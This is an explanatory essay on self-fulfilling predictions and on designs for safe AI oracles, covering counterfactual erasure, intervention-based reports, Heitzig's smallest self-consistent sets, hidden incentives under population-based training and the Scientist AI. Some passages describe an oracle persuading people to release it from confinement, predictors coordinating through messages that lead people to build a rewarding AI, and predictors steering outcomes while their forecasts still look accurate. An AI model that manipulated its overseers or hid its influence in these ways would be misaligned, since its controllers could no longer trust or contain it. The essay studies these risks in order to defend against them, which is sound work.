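Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces economists' debate about public predictions to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because a public forecast can defeat itself. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, responded by proving that a self-consistent forecast can exist. For a single probability, suppose we plot the resulting probability against the announced one. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal, at some point. Their proofs did not provide an efficient way to find that point.

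Machine-learning researchers took up the problem under the name of performative prediction, meaning prediction that changes the probability of what it predicts. In the main example of Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, a lender estimates that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges her a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Their framework represents this with a function D(θ), the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. If ℓ is the loss, the *performative risk* of the model is its expected loss on the data it brings about:

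PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk, meaning the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data it brings about. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that this model brings about. In the bank example, 0.5 is stable, and 0 and 1 are optimal.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal forecasts with a biased coin. In a simplified version, the forecast for heads is 0.5 + θ and the resulting probability of heads is 0.5 + μ + εθ, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is the influence of the forecast. The stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε). If ε is positive but small, the optimal forecast is more extreme than the stable one and exaggerates the true probability. If ε is negative, as when a warning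 prompts people to prevent the danger, the optimal forecast is less extreme and understates it.

Developers usually deal with shifting data by retraining. Suppose a predictor announces the same probability of failure for many similar banks, and its developers then refit it to the share that failed. If the first forecast is 0, 10% of the banks fail, so the next forecast is 0.1. The next two are 0.18 and 0.244, and the forecasts continue towards 0.5. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model if the loss is smooth and curved enough and the data respond weakly enough to the model. In the bank example, the condition is that s is less than 1. Without such a condition, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, a forecast of at least 0.5 makes the outcome 0 and a lower forecast makes it 1, so the retrained forecast alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

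Retraining of this kind does not account for the forecast's effect on the data, so it finds the accurate forecast of 0.5. A procedure that accounted for this effect and lowered the performative risk in small steps would end at 0 if it started below 0.5, and at 1 if it started above. What happens to the bank would then depend on the predictor's initial guess.

Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are close together when the data respond weakly to the model and the loss is strongly curved. For the bank, their bound on the distance is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the two models could still be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk, as it does for the bank.

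Perdomo reaches a similar result in a different way. He proves that a learning algorithm can efficiently find forecasts that match outcomes, even if people's response changes abruptly as the forecast changes, as long as the algorithm can partly randomize its forecasts. He then gives an example in which such forecasts are as bad as possible. In this example, a forecast of up to 0.5 leads to an outcome probability one percentage point above the forecast, and a higher forecast leads to one that is one point below. Forecasts that match outcomes stay very close to 0.5 and have an expected squared error of about 0.25, while forecasts of 0 and 1 have an error of 0.01.

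Perdomo concludes that a good predictor must steer outcomes as well as forecast them accurately. Oesterheld and colleagues treat steering as a danger, because they want a predictor whose only aim is to give reports people can rely on. The disagreement is partly about what the score represents. If the loss included the damage done by a failed bank, the predictor's users might well want it to steer towards safety. Squared error leaves out that damage, and a predictor that minimises it can have a reason to ruin the bank.

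### More than one accurate forecast

Requiring a self-consistent forecast does not always remove the predictor's influence over what happens. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example of a bank run, a newspaper's AI can announce a probability of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 and be correct each time. The expected squared error of a self-consistent forecast is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at both 0.1 and 0.9 and 0.24 at 0.6. A predictor that gave only accurate forecasts would still gain by avoiding 0.6, but between 0.1 and 0.9 it would have no incentive to choose the forecast that leaves the bank safer.

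The special scoring rules for two outcomes have the same problem. They make the best forecast almost accurate, but when several forecasts are self-consistent, they favour either the lowest or the highest. An auditor who checked the forecasts against the outcomes would find them correct, and could easily miss that a different forecast would have been just as correct and kept the bank from failing.

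*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) argues that the danger comes from this choice, not from influence in itself, since people consult a predictor because they want its answers to affect what they do. Any rule for selecting among self-consistent answers gives the predictor discretion, which a capable system could use to bring about outcomes that suit it. For instance, a predictor scored on accuracy might choose the answer that leads to a more predictable world.

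### People who believe that an AI has predicted them

All of this depends on people responding to predictions. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested whether they do, using four online studies with 1,305 participants. The main task was a version of Newcomb's problem, a decision theory puzzle. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted she would take both. Participants did not see the prediction before choosing, but they knew the contents of Box B could no longer change. Whatever Box B held, taking both boxes paid $1 more than taking Box B alone.

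In the first study, 41 of 100 participants gave up the guaranteed dollar and took only Box B. When a random wheel determined the contents instead, 26 of 100 did so. In the second study, with 601 participants, 42% to 45% gave up the dollar with the AI and 15.3% with a random device. Across both studies, the supposed AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.45 to 4.70. Human experts' predictions also had this effect in a third study, in which 303 people read stories about similar choices, such as whether to attend another job interview. They chose the equivalent of Box B alone in 26.7% of cases with an AI prediction, 36.6% with a human expert's prediction and 10.6% with no prediction.

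No AI made predictions in these studies. Participants chose before seeing the supposed prediction, so its content could not have affected them. Their choices changed because they believed a prediction existed, which is a different causal route from the arrow between answer and outcome in the online-prediction diagram.

The fourth study comes closer to testing that arrow. 201 people made the same choice five times and learned after each round what the AI had supposedly predicted. About half were always told it had predicted both boxes, and the rest were always told it had predicted Box B alone. The share of correct predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, even though the predictions never changed. The rise came mainly from the first group, about 69% of whom were taking both boxes by the last round.

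Repeating one prediction changed people's later choices in a way that made the prediction more accurate. Naito and Shirado consider this consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy, but ordinary learning could also account for much of it, since someone who keeps finding Box B empty has good reason to take Box A as well. On either explanation, a predictor scored on accuracy could have gained by repeating the prediction. The experimenters had fixed the AI's predictions in advance, and it had no score to improve, so the study is evidence that predictions can influence choices in the way such an incentive requires, but not that the AI had the incentive.

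## Can the question or the scoring be changed so that influence earns nothing?

A forecast can change events only if someone reads it, so one remedy is to score only the forecasts that nobody reads. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed this design in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* and called it a counterfactual oracle. An oracle is an AI system that can act only by answering questions.

### Scoring only the unread answers

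The predictor commits to an answer, and then a random draw determines what happens next. With a small probability, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome, and has an automated evaluator compare the two. Otherwise, the predictor receives a reward of zero and the system shuts it down before anyone reads the answer.

Let I be 1 if the system erases the answer and 0 if it doesn't. If F is the quantity to forecast, o is the answer and S is a proper scoring rule, the reward is

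I × S(F, o)

Answers that people read always score zero, so the predictor does best by choosing the answer that scores highest when nobody reads it. That answer is E(F | erasure), the expected value of F given erasure. An unread answer can't change F, so the scoring rule's guarantee, which failed in the bank example, holds again.

Besides distorted forecasts, Armstrong and O'Rourke worried that a predictor could talk people into releasing it from confinement. They assumed that the predictor was arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would get it released, after which it could collect the maximum reward. Under their design that answer earns nothing, because by the time people read it, the predictor's episode has already ended with a reward of zero.

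In their 2019 paper on agent incentives, Everitt and colleagues describe the training procedure as the toss of a biased coin and draw a diagram for each result. Each diagram breaks the path from the answer, through the state of the world, to the reward. In "read mode" the reward is fixed at 0, which removes the arrows into it. The answer can still change the world, but the predictor gains nothing by changing it. In "reward mode" nobody reads the answer, which removes the arrow from the answer to the world. When a machine receives the correct answer, such as the share price a week later, it awards 1 for a match and −1 for a miss. The predictor would still gain from a different world, so the world has value of control, but the predictor can't affect it.

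A single diagram covering both modes would need all of these arrows, since each is present in one mode or the other. The graphical test would then find a complete path and report a possible incentive, although the equations rule it out. A twin network avoids this by drawing the world twice, once as it is and once as it would be under some change. Everitt and colleagues use one in their paper on safety frameworks, following a technique that Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl published in 1994. For the bank, it looks like this:

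```
report ----> bank, if depositors read the report
  |                        ^
  |                        |
  |               state of the bank's
  |                loans and deposits
  |                        |
  |                        v
  |          bank, if nobody reads the report ----> score
  |                                                   ^
  |                                                   |
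  +---------------------------------------------------+
```

The two copies of the bank have the same loans and deposits. The report affects only the upper copy, and only the lower copy affects the score. This removes the path from the report to the score through the bank and leaves only the direct one. The predictor can therefore raise its score only by more accurately describing the world in which nobody reads its report.

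### An honest answer that is wrong for its reader

Suppose that the bank from the previous section fails with probability 0.2 when depositors see no forecast, and with probability 0.1 + 0.8p when they read a forecast of p. The expected squared error of an erased forecast is

(p − 0.2)² + 0.16

The best report is now the honest one, 0.2, with an expected error of 0.16. Forecasts of 0 and 1, which scored best when depositors read every forecast, have expected errors of 0.20 and 0.80. The predictor therefore no longer has an incentive to influence the bank. But when depositors read the 0.2 forecast, the failure rate rises to 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.26, so the forecast is six percentage points too low.

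Armstrong and O'Rourke produced the same effect in a small experiment. They trained a simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, using only erased answers. When people could read the prediction, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on read ones. Even perfect predictions of the unread profits would have a mean squared error of about 19 when people read them. The experiment confirms that a network can learn the unread answer and that this answer misleads readers. It did not test whether erasure prevents manipulation, because the network had no way to exploit its influence.

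Heitzig objects that the counterfactual question describes the wrong world, because it assumes nobody will read the answer, while anyone who asks it expects to read the answer. This is a strong objection for a depositor, but a regulator might well want a forecast that assumes no readers, because it gives the risk before anyone has reacted. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future dangers usually hope their response will make the forecast wrong.

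### What erasure assumes

The draw that decides whether an answer is erased must not depend on the answer or the outcome. If it depended on the answer, a predictor could gain by making erasure less likely, because erased answers are penalized by their squared error and earn at most zero, while answers that people read always earn zero. If it depended on the outcome, for example because operators erased answers only in quiet weeks, the predictor would learn the failure rate for quiet weeks.

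Erased answers must also stay secret until the evaluator has scored them, because even an occasional leak gives the predictor an incentive to understate the risk. If one in ten leaks to the depositors, the failure rate across all erased answers becomes 0.19 + 0.08p. The report with the lowest expected error is then about 0.18, although the bank fails about 20.4% of the time when that report is made.

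The evaluator has to learn the outcome without help from people who have seen the answer, and must itself resist manipulation. This limits the questions users can ask. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, a forecast of whether a medical treatment will work is informative only if someone tests the treatment even when the forecast has been erased. Advice on how to have a healthy climate in a hundred years, an example from Everitt and colleagues' paper on safety frameworks, would take a century to score. Erasure also makes training data scarce. If the system erases 1% of answers, getting a thousand scored forecasts takes about 100,000 questions, and users get no answer to the thousand that are scored.

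*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* suggests avoiding this last drawback by erasing answers only inside the model that the predictor uses to choose its answers. That model must then predict how people respond to a blank screen, although its data contains no examples of this.

A further assumption is that people have no other predictor to consult when an answer is erased. Suppose there are two identical predictors, each with its own rare erasures, and depositors consult the second whenever the first is blank. If the second reports 0.2, the bank fails with probability 0.26 when the first answer is erased, so the first predictor learns to report 0.26. Once the second also learns to report 0.26, the failure rate becomes 0.308, and both reports keep rising towards 0.5. Together the predictors more than double the failure rate that would hold if nobody read a prediction, even though neither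 earns anything for an answer that people read. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid users to put an erased question to a second oracle. A shared random draw that erases every answer at once would also work here.

The discussion under *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* describes a stranger way a shared draw could fail. A predictor that isn't sure it is the only one might answer with a message that leads people to build an AI that rewards every predictor that sent such a message. According to one reply, the plan works only if that AI appears before the scoring deadline and the other predictor's message goes unread. The climb to 0.5 is the more pressing concern because it requires only ordinary learning.

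Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read the scored answers but restricts the predictor to a short list of harmless-looking ones. This limits the damage an answer can do, but the predictor can still have an incentive to influence the outcome. For the slightly riskier bank in the previous section, a forecast of 1 scored better than a forecast of 0. If the predictor could answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether that bank will fail, and depositors treated these answers as forecasts of 1 and 0, it would still gain by answering "yes". This would be true even if "no" were the better guess when nobody hears the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend this design for questions where hearing the answer doesn't change which answer is best.

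### Asking what each report would cause

Users can ask about the effect of a report instead of ignoring it. They ask how likely the bank is to fail if the report is p, for every possible p, which is written P(failure | do(report = p)) in Pearl's notation. A correct predictor returns the line 0.1 + 0.8p, and a separate search finds the self-consistent forecast, 0.5.

The "do" is essential, because a predictor that treats its own report as evidence can reach absurd conclusions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who knew where the prize was and always opened the right box. From the expert's choice of box 1, the model correctly infers that the prize is there. The model must then choose without information about where the prize is, so it picks at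 random. If it treats its own choice as it treated the expert's, it becomes certain of winning whichever box it picked. The probability stays at one half if it treats the choice as an intervention.

Evidence doesn't always correct this mistake. Ortega and colleagues also consider a gambling machine with five arms, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An imperfect expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose a model trained on this expert pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The loss should divide the odds that arm 3, rather than any given other arm, is the best by three. But a model that treats its own pull as if the expert had made it also multiplies those odds by six, so they double after a loss. In two of three sample runs of twenty pulls, a model that made this mistake settled on a wrong arm. A model that treated its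 pulls as interventions moved towards the best arm in all three.

The bank's predictor could make the same mistake. Suppose its records contain forecasts by an examiner who had seen the banks' accounts. Many banks failed after high forecasts, partly because the examiner knew which banks had bad loans. A predictor that conditions on its own report of 0.9 would infer that this bank has bad loans too. Many false reports could then look self-consistent, just as either box looked certain to hold the prize.

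Records alone may not be enough to learn the right answer, since two causal structures can fit the same records. Ortega and colleagues propose a training method called counterfactual teaching. The model acts, an expert who knows the hidden facts reveals what she would have done in the same position, and the model's loss depends on the probability it had given to her action. No learning signal passes back through the model's own action. The method requires an expert to be available during training, and Ortega and colleagues left open how to do without one when the records omit something the expert knew. The problem is small when the model's other observations already reveal the hidden facts.

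In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) design the Scientist AI to treat reports as interventions. Its predictor trains on a fixed dataset and answers questions of the form "what if the system released the forecast q?". Each such question has one correct answer given the data and the predictor's starting assumptions, so the predictor itself never has to find a self-consistent forecast. They suggest including small, artificial cases of self-fulfilling prediction in the data so that the predictor can learn what effects its releases have.

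### Who chooses among self-consistent answers?

The system still has to release a forecast, and several forecasts might each come true if announced. In the bank example, this holds for 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so knowing how depositors would react to every report does not determine which one to announce.

Bengio and colleagues assign that decision to the scaffold, ordinary code outside the predictor. Its rules must be explicit and open to audit. They can favour the candidate with the lowest predicted probability of harm, in which case the scaffold would announce 0.1. If no forecast is self-consistent, the scaffold can release the one that comes closest.

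The scaffold can also withhold a forecast. A guardrail compares the predicted log-odds of harm with and without the forecast's release, and withholds the forecast if releasing it would raise them by at least a set threshold. For the bank with only one self-consistent forecast, announcing 0.5 raises the probability of failure from 0.2 to 0.5, an increase of about 1.39 in log-odds. With a lower threshold, the system would withhold this forecast even though it is accurate, and the failure rate would stay at 0.2.

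This is a sensible way to make the choice, since it puts responsibility on people who can defend their criteria. It still depends on the predictor's estimates of harm, which an auditor of the rules can't verify by reading the code alone. Bengio and colleagues also assume that silence is the cautious option. If depositors learn that the system withholds alarming forecasts, its silence could also start a bank run.

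### The smallest self-consistent set

Heitzig wants to remove the choice by having the system report a set of probabilities. Let f(C) be the probability of the event after the system announces the set C. The empty set, ∅, means that the system refuses to answer, so f(∅) = 0.2 for the bank.

Requiring that f(C) fall inside C is not enough to determine the answer. "Somewhere between 0 and 1" always passes, and there may be no smallest answer that does. If 0.1 and 0.9 are both self-consistent forecasts, the sets {0.1} and {0.9} both pass and do not overlap, so someone would again have to choose.

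Heitzig's condition is stricter. A reader who hears C may narrow it to some smaller set C′ and act on that. The announced set must contain every probability that such a reading could bring about, and no others. To express this, Heitzig defines an operator that collects the results of all the possible readings:

F(C) = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}

A set is self-consistent in this strong sense if F(C) = C. The system reports the smallest such set.

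A theorem of Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski guarantees that a smallest such set exists. The proof needs only that enlarging C never removes anything from F(C), which holds because a larger set has more subsets. A set C is *sealed* if F(C) ⊆ C, meaning that no reading of it leads outside it. The full range from 0 to 1 is sealed, so at least one sealed set exists. Let K be the set of probabilities that belong to every sealed set.

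1. K lies inside each sealed set C, so F(K) ⊆ F(C) ⊆ C. Since F(K) lies inside every sealed set, F(K) ⊆ K.
2. Applying F to both sides gives F(F(K)) ⊆ F(K). So F(K) is itself sealed, and therefore K ⊆ F(K).

Together these give F(K) = K. Every other self-consistent set is sealed and so contains K, so K is the smallest. The empty set is a subset of every set, so f(∅) always belongs to K, and K can't be empty. The proof doesn't require people to react smoothly or in any particular direction.

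For practical use, Heitzig restricts the answers to intervals, and F(C) becomes the smallest interval containing all the reactions. Suppose that depositors react to the highest probability in the interval they hear, so that a top value of u leads to a failure rate of 0.1 + 0.8u. The calculation starts from the no-answer rate of 0.2:

- A reader of 0.2 brings about 0.26, so the interval grows to [0.2, 0.26].
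- A reader who acts on 0.26 brings about 0.308, so it grows to [0.2, 0.308].
- The next upper limits are about 0.346 and 0.377, and they approach 0.5.

The growth stops at 0.5, because 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. The system reports that the probability of failure is between 0.2 and 0.5. The probability becomes 0.5 if depositors act on the top of that range and 0.26 if they act on the bottom, so the report is correct either way.

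Heitzig proves that, under two conditions that the bank example meets, the answer always runs from the no-answer probability to the self-consistent forecast that repeated updating would reach. The first condition is that the resulting probability must change continuously and never fall as a single announced value rises. The second is that the reaction to a set of values must lie within the range of reactions to its individual members.

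A warning that prompts people to prevent a danger breaks the first condition. Suppose a flood has a probability of 0.6 without a forecast and 0.6 − 0.5p after a forecast of p, because residents reinforce the riverbanks. The self-consistent forecast is 0.4, but the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 isn't a valid answer, since residents who act on 0.6 reduce the probability to 0.3. If residents always act on some value in the interval they hear, the smallest valid interval is 0.3 to 0.6. The method still works, but the simple formula no longer gives the answer.

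Reporting an interval gives up part of the strict condition, because the interval includes values that no reading produces. In the bank's case, no value between 0.2 and 0.5 leads to a failure rate of 0.23. Without the restriction to intervals, the answer would be an awkward list: 0.2, 0.26, 0.308 and so on, together with 0.5.

The smallest set can also leave out self-consistent forecasts that readers might want to know about. Heitzig's example is a founder who asks about her startup's chances. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be accurate if announced, and with no forecast the chance of success is 0.4. The smallest set contains 0.1 but not 0.8 or 0.9, because readers who start from 0.4 and keep updating drift downwards. A variant that must include every self-consistent forecast reports 0.1 to 0.9. Heitzig accepts that choosing between the two versions is a modelling decision. The designer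 makes it once, in advance, so the predictor has no discretion over individual answers, but the choice may greatly change what the founder hears.

### Comparing the remedies

All of these methods agree when readers have no effect on the outcome, because Heitzig's set then shrinks to the ordinary forecast. They differ for questions like the one about the bank:

| Remedy | Answer for the bank | What it removes | Cost in usefulness | Main assumptions |
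|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring only unread answers | 0.2, although the rate becomes 0.26 once depositors read it | The gain from influencing the outcome | Wrong for readers who react; few scored answers | Independent erasure, no leaks, prompt and secure scoring, no substitute predictor |
| Reports as interventions, with audited selection | 0.5, or silence | The predictor's discretion over which self-consistent answer to release | People must agree on criteria; the guardrail may withhold accurate answers | Good estimates for reports that nobody has made; no reward for the effects of a release |
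| Heitzig's smallest set | 0.2 to 0.5 | Case-by-case choice among self-consistent answers | Wide intervals; may omit some self-consistent forecasts | The same, plus good estimates of how people react to sets |

Those reactions are hard to estimate because outcomes are known only for the reports the system made. Heitzig lists this as an open question. Reactions to sets are harder to estimate than reactions to single numbers, since few people have received a forecast as a set.

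Of the three, only erasure removes the incentive from a predictor scored on what really happens after it answers. The other two change what the system releases and rely on the training process to keep the predictor honest. Suppose an evaluator scored the bank's predictor on what happened after each release. An honest predictor would lead the search to release 0.5, the forecast with the highest expected error. A predictor that put the chance of failure at 0 whatever the report would lead either method to release 0 and score better. Heitzig and Bengio and colleagues therefore both require that the predictor receive no learning signal through the choice of what to release.

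## Which training procedures leave the predictor indifferent to outcomes?

A loss function measures a predictor's errors, but developers also decide which trained version to keep, when to stop training and what data to collect next. Any of these decisions can reward a predictor for influencing events, even if the loss function does not.

Suppose developers train three predictors on records of banks whose depositors saw no forecast. As in the previous section, 20% of such banks fail, and a bank whose depositors read a forecast of p fails with probability 0.1 + 0.8p. Training involves some randomness, so the three versions announce slightly different probabilities:

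| Forecast | Expected squared error on old records | Expected squared error after release | Failure rate after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.1625 | 0.1765 | 0.22 |
| 0.20 | 0.1600 | 0.1960 | 0.26 |
| 0.25 | 0.1625 | 0.2125 | 0.30 |

Developers who test the versions on more of the old records will keep the one that forecasts 0.20. If they instead release each version to a different group of banks and keep the one with the lowest error, they will keep the one that forecasts 0.15. This forecast is the furthest of the three from the failure rate it causes, but it has the lowest error because it makes the banks' survival more predictable. If the developers keep making small random changes and selecting in this way, the forecast will fall to 0.

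Each version learned only from fixed records, where its forecasts could not affect the outcomes. The incentive comes from comparing versions after release, when a forecast can affect what the bank does and, through that, the score that decides which version is kept.

### Revealing a hidden incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, demonstrated this effect in simulations. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change that a learner's behaviour causes in its own data. They call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve the learner's score, and *hidden* if the learner acts as though the incentive did not exist. A new training method can *reveal* the incentive, so that the learner starts to exploit it, even if the loss function stays the same.

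In the first test, a predictor guesses two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so the best guess for each is 0. But if the predictor guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly 0 at the next step. Guessing just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error and removes the other number's variance at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, a predictor that always does this has a total expected error of about 1.25 per step, compared with 2 if it always guesses 0.

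Ordinary gradient descent does not lead the predictor to this trick. It adjusts the guesses to reduce the current error, and the current variance depends on the previous guess, which the predictor can no longer change. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20% and randomly alters settings such as the learning rate. A learner that has been guessing above 0.5 has a lower error, so the method tends to copy it. With large populations, the learners often ended up using the trick.

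The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Its rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting gains half a point now and loses a full point at the next step, so an agent that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −1/2. The agent's objective counts only the immediate reward, so it passes the test if it defects. Defecting is the desired behaviour despite its lower average, because an agent that ignores later rewards has no reason to change its surroundings for later gain. The agents nearly always defected when trained without selection among learners, but they often cooperated with population-based training.

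Cooperation emerged partly because selection can compare results over several steps, which is long enough for cooperation to improve a learner's score. But cooperation also appeared when the method compared learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated just before, so cooperators tend to have good scores when the method compares them.

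A control experiment with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it, supports this explanation. An agent that tends to repeat its actions mostly receives the −1/2 for defecting twice and the 0 for cooperating twice, which makes cooperation look better than it is. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent kept cooperating most of the time, although the experiment had no selection among learners and counted only immediate rewards. This cooperation persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. The agent always learned to defect unless the experimenters set starting conditions that favoured cooperation.

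Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy, which moves the learners among several copies of the environment. If a learner gives up reward now, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next, so selection no longer favours giving up reward. In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level seen without selection, and no Q-learning agent ended up mostly cooperating. But with only ten learners and selection after every step, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

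### Selection in a news recommender

The same paper describes a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts which article a reader will click and puts that article at the top of the page. Seeing an article always raises that type of reader's interest in its topic. Readers also become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interests them. The network can therefore become more accurate without modelling its readers any better, if they come to like what it shows or if the unpredictable ones leave.

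Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without, using the same random seeds. Each trial had 20 recommenders, and in the trials with population-based training, the group copied its most accurate members every ten steps. This made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster, and interests changed more overall. The audience typically shrank to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps.

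More accurate recommenders might change their readers more in any case, so it is fairer to compare recommenders of equal accuracy. Those trained with selection changed their readers less than the others did when accuracy was below 60%, but more when it was above 60%.

The simulation shows that selection can amplify a recommender's influence, but it gives little evidence of how large the effect is on real news sites. The simulated readers change by design, whichever training method the recommender uses. The result also depends on the audience starting out evenly mixed and on readers coming and going faster than their interests change.

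Context swapping had no significant effect on how much the readers changed when it was combined with population-based training, and it mainly hampered learning when used without that training. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable here because the copies of the environment drift apart, so the best recommendation in one may be a poor choice in the next. This is a serious limitation because real audiences also differ from one another.

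### The Scientist AI

Context swapping tries to hide an incentive that the environment still contains. Bengio and colleagues instead want a training process that never rewards a predictor for its influence. Their Scientist AI is a project of LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to start the predictor from a neutral point and train it towards a neutral target without introducing goals along the way.

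The starting point is a network with random parameters, which is very unlikely to have a coherent goal. The target is a Bayesian posterior. To define it, the designers choose a prior, P₀, which gives a starting probability to every causal model of the world that the system can express. Each model then gains or loses probability according to how well it explains a fixed dataset, D. The resulting probability of a statement y, given x, is

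P(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D)

The posterior may be wrong if the data are poor, but it does not depend on any preference about outcomes. The training objective, J(Q), measures how far the predictor Q is from the posterior, and is zero only if Q matches the posterior on every question.

For the route between them, Bengio and colleagues require that the objective, the parameter updates and the choice among saved versions not depend on the consequences of releasing the predictor's answers, whether those consequences are real, predicted or desired. This rules out selecting the bank's predictor by its error after release, population-based training on deployed accuracy, and the usual way of training chatbots, in which people reward the answers they like.

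The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers. Training penalizes it for disagreeing with the posterior about those effects, but not for causing them. One suggested way to do this is to split the training objective in two. The first part trains the predictor's beliefs about what produced the records, and the second trains its forecasts of the future from those beliefs. No learning signal passes back from the second part to the first, so training the forecasts cannot change the predictor's explanation of the past.

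### Shuffling the future

In addition to a rule that the training code must not use certain signals, Bengio and colleagues look for a mathematical property that a predictor without preferences should have. Fornasiere and colleagues describe a goal-directed system as one that prefers one outcome to another when everything else is equal. We can test for such a preference by swapping outcomes that the prior treats alike and checking whether the predictor's answers change.

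For example, suppose a fair coin will decide tomorrow whether a ship sails north or south. If we swap heads with tails and north with south, along with everything that follows from them, the new set of futures is just as probable as the old one. A predictor with no preference between the directions should therefore answer every swapped question as it answered the original, while one that tried to send the ship north would answer some of them differently.

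More formally, let a world be a complete history of everything the system can describe. A shuffle, σ, matches every world with exactly one world, and meets two conditions:

- Both worlds have the same past.
- Every event E has the same prior probability as its shuffled version, so P₀(σE) = P₀(E).

A predictor is *consequence-invariant* if, for every such shuffle and every question that it can answer in both forms,

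Q(σy | σx) = Q(y | x)

The Bayesian posterior has this property, and the proof takes three steps:

1. By definition, P(σy | σx) = P₀(σy and σx and D) / P₀(σx and D).
2. The dataset lies in the past, which the shuffle leaves alone, so D = σD. The numerator is therefore the prior probability of the shuffled version of "y and x and D", and the denominator is that of the shuffled version of "x and D".
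3. Shuffling preserves prior probabilities, so the fraction equals P₀(y and x and D) / P₀(x and D), which is P(y | x).

A predictor that gives the same answer to every question is invariant, so invariance does not guarantee quality. A half-trained predictor is almost certainly not invariant, because its errors are unlikely to be symmetrical. Bengio and colleagues therefore apply the requirement to training. If σQ is the predictor that answers each question as Q answers the shuffled version, the objective must satisfy J(σQ) = J(Q). An update from σQ to σQ′ must also be exactly as likely as one from Q to Q′.

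### A random walk that follows its forecasts

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the definition with a marker on a number line. It starts at 0 and moves one place left or right at each step. The predictor announces the probability of a move to the right. If that probability is between 1/4 and 3/4, the marker then moves right with that probability. Every forecast in this range is accurate, so a predictor could steer the marker without giving a wrong probability.

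To steer it to 3, the predictor would announce 3/4 whenever the marker is to the left of 3, and 1/4 whenever it is to the right. Now consider a shuffle that reverses every random draw and every released forecast, so that each path becomes its mirror image. If the prior treats all released forecasts as equally likely, this shuffle preserves prior probabilities. A consequence-invariant predictor must then satisfy

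Q(right | z) = Q(left | −z) = 1 − Q(right | −z)

where z is the marker's position. If it announces 3/4 at position 1, it must announce 1/4 at position −1, and at 0 it must announce 1/2. The rule that steers to 3 announces 3/4 at all of these positions, so no consequence-invariant predictor can follow it.

The example has two stated limits. First, the mirror shuffle does not prevent steering toward a target that it leaves in place. A predictor passes the mirror test if it announces 3/4 to the left of 0, 1/2 at 0 and 1/4 to the right. In the long run, this predictor would keep the marker at 0 or next to it about 78% of the time, whereas without steering the marker would wander ever further away.

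This steering also makes the walk easier to forecast, lowering the expected squared error from 0.25 to 0.1875 at every position except 0. The mirror test therefore does not rule out a preference for predictable outcomes, which a score for accuracy after release would reward. Heitzig warned that the same preference could guide a choice among self-consistent answers.

The second limit is that the protection depends on the number of shuffles and on whether the predictor's language can express the shuffled events. With only the mirror shuffle, a predictor could steer to 3 when the marker is on the right and to −3 when it is on the left, and so reach its preferred target about half the time. Bengio and colleagues describe a variant with stronger protection, in which the positions form a circle and a random offset moves the marker after the predictor's release. All positions are then interchangeable,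 so the predictor cannot favour any of them. Their paper does not analyse how many such symmetries a realistic setting would have.

### The chance of a dangerous predictor

In practice, training only approximates the posterior, so the trained predictor may be unsafe even if the posterior is proven neutral. Bengio and colleagues therefore bound the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor.

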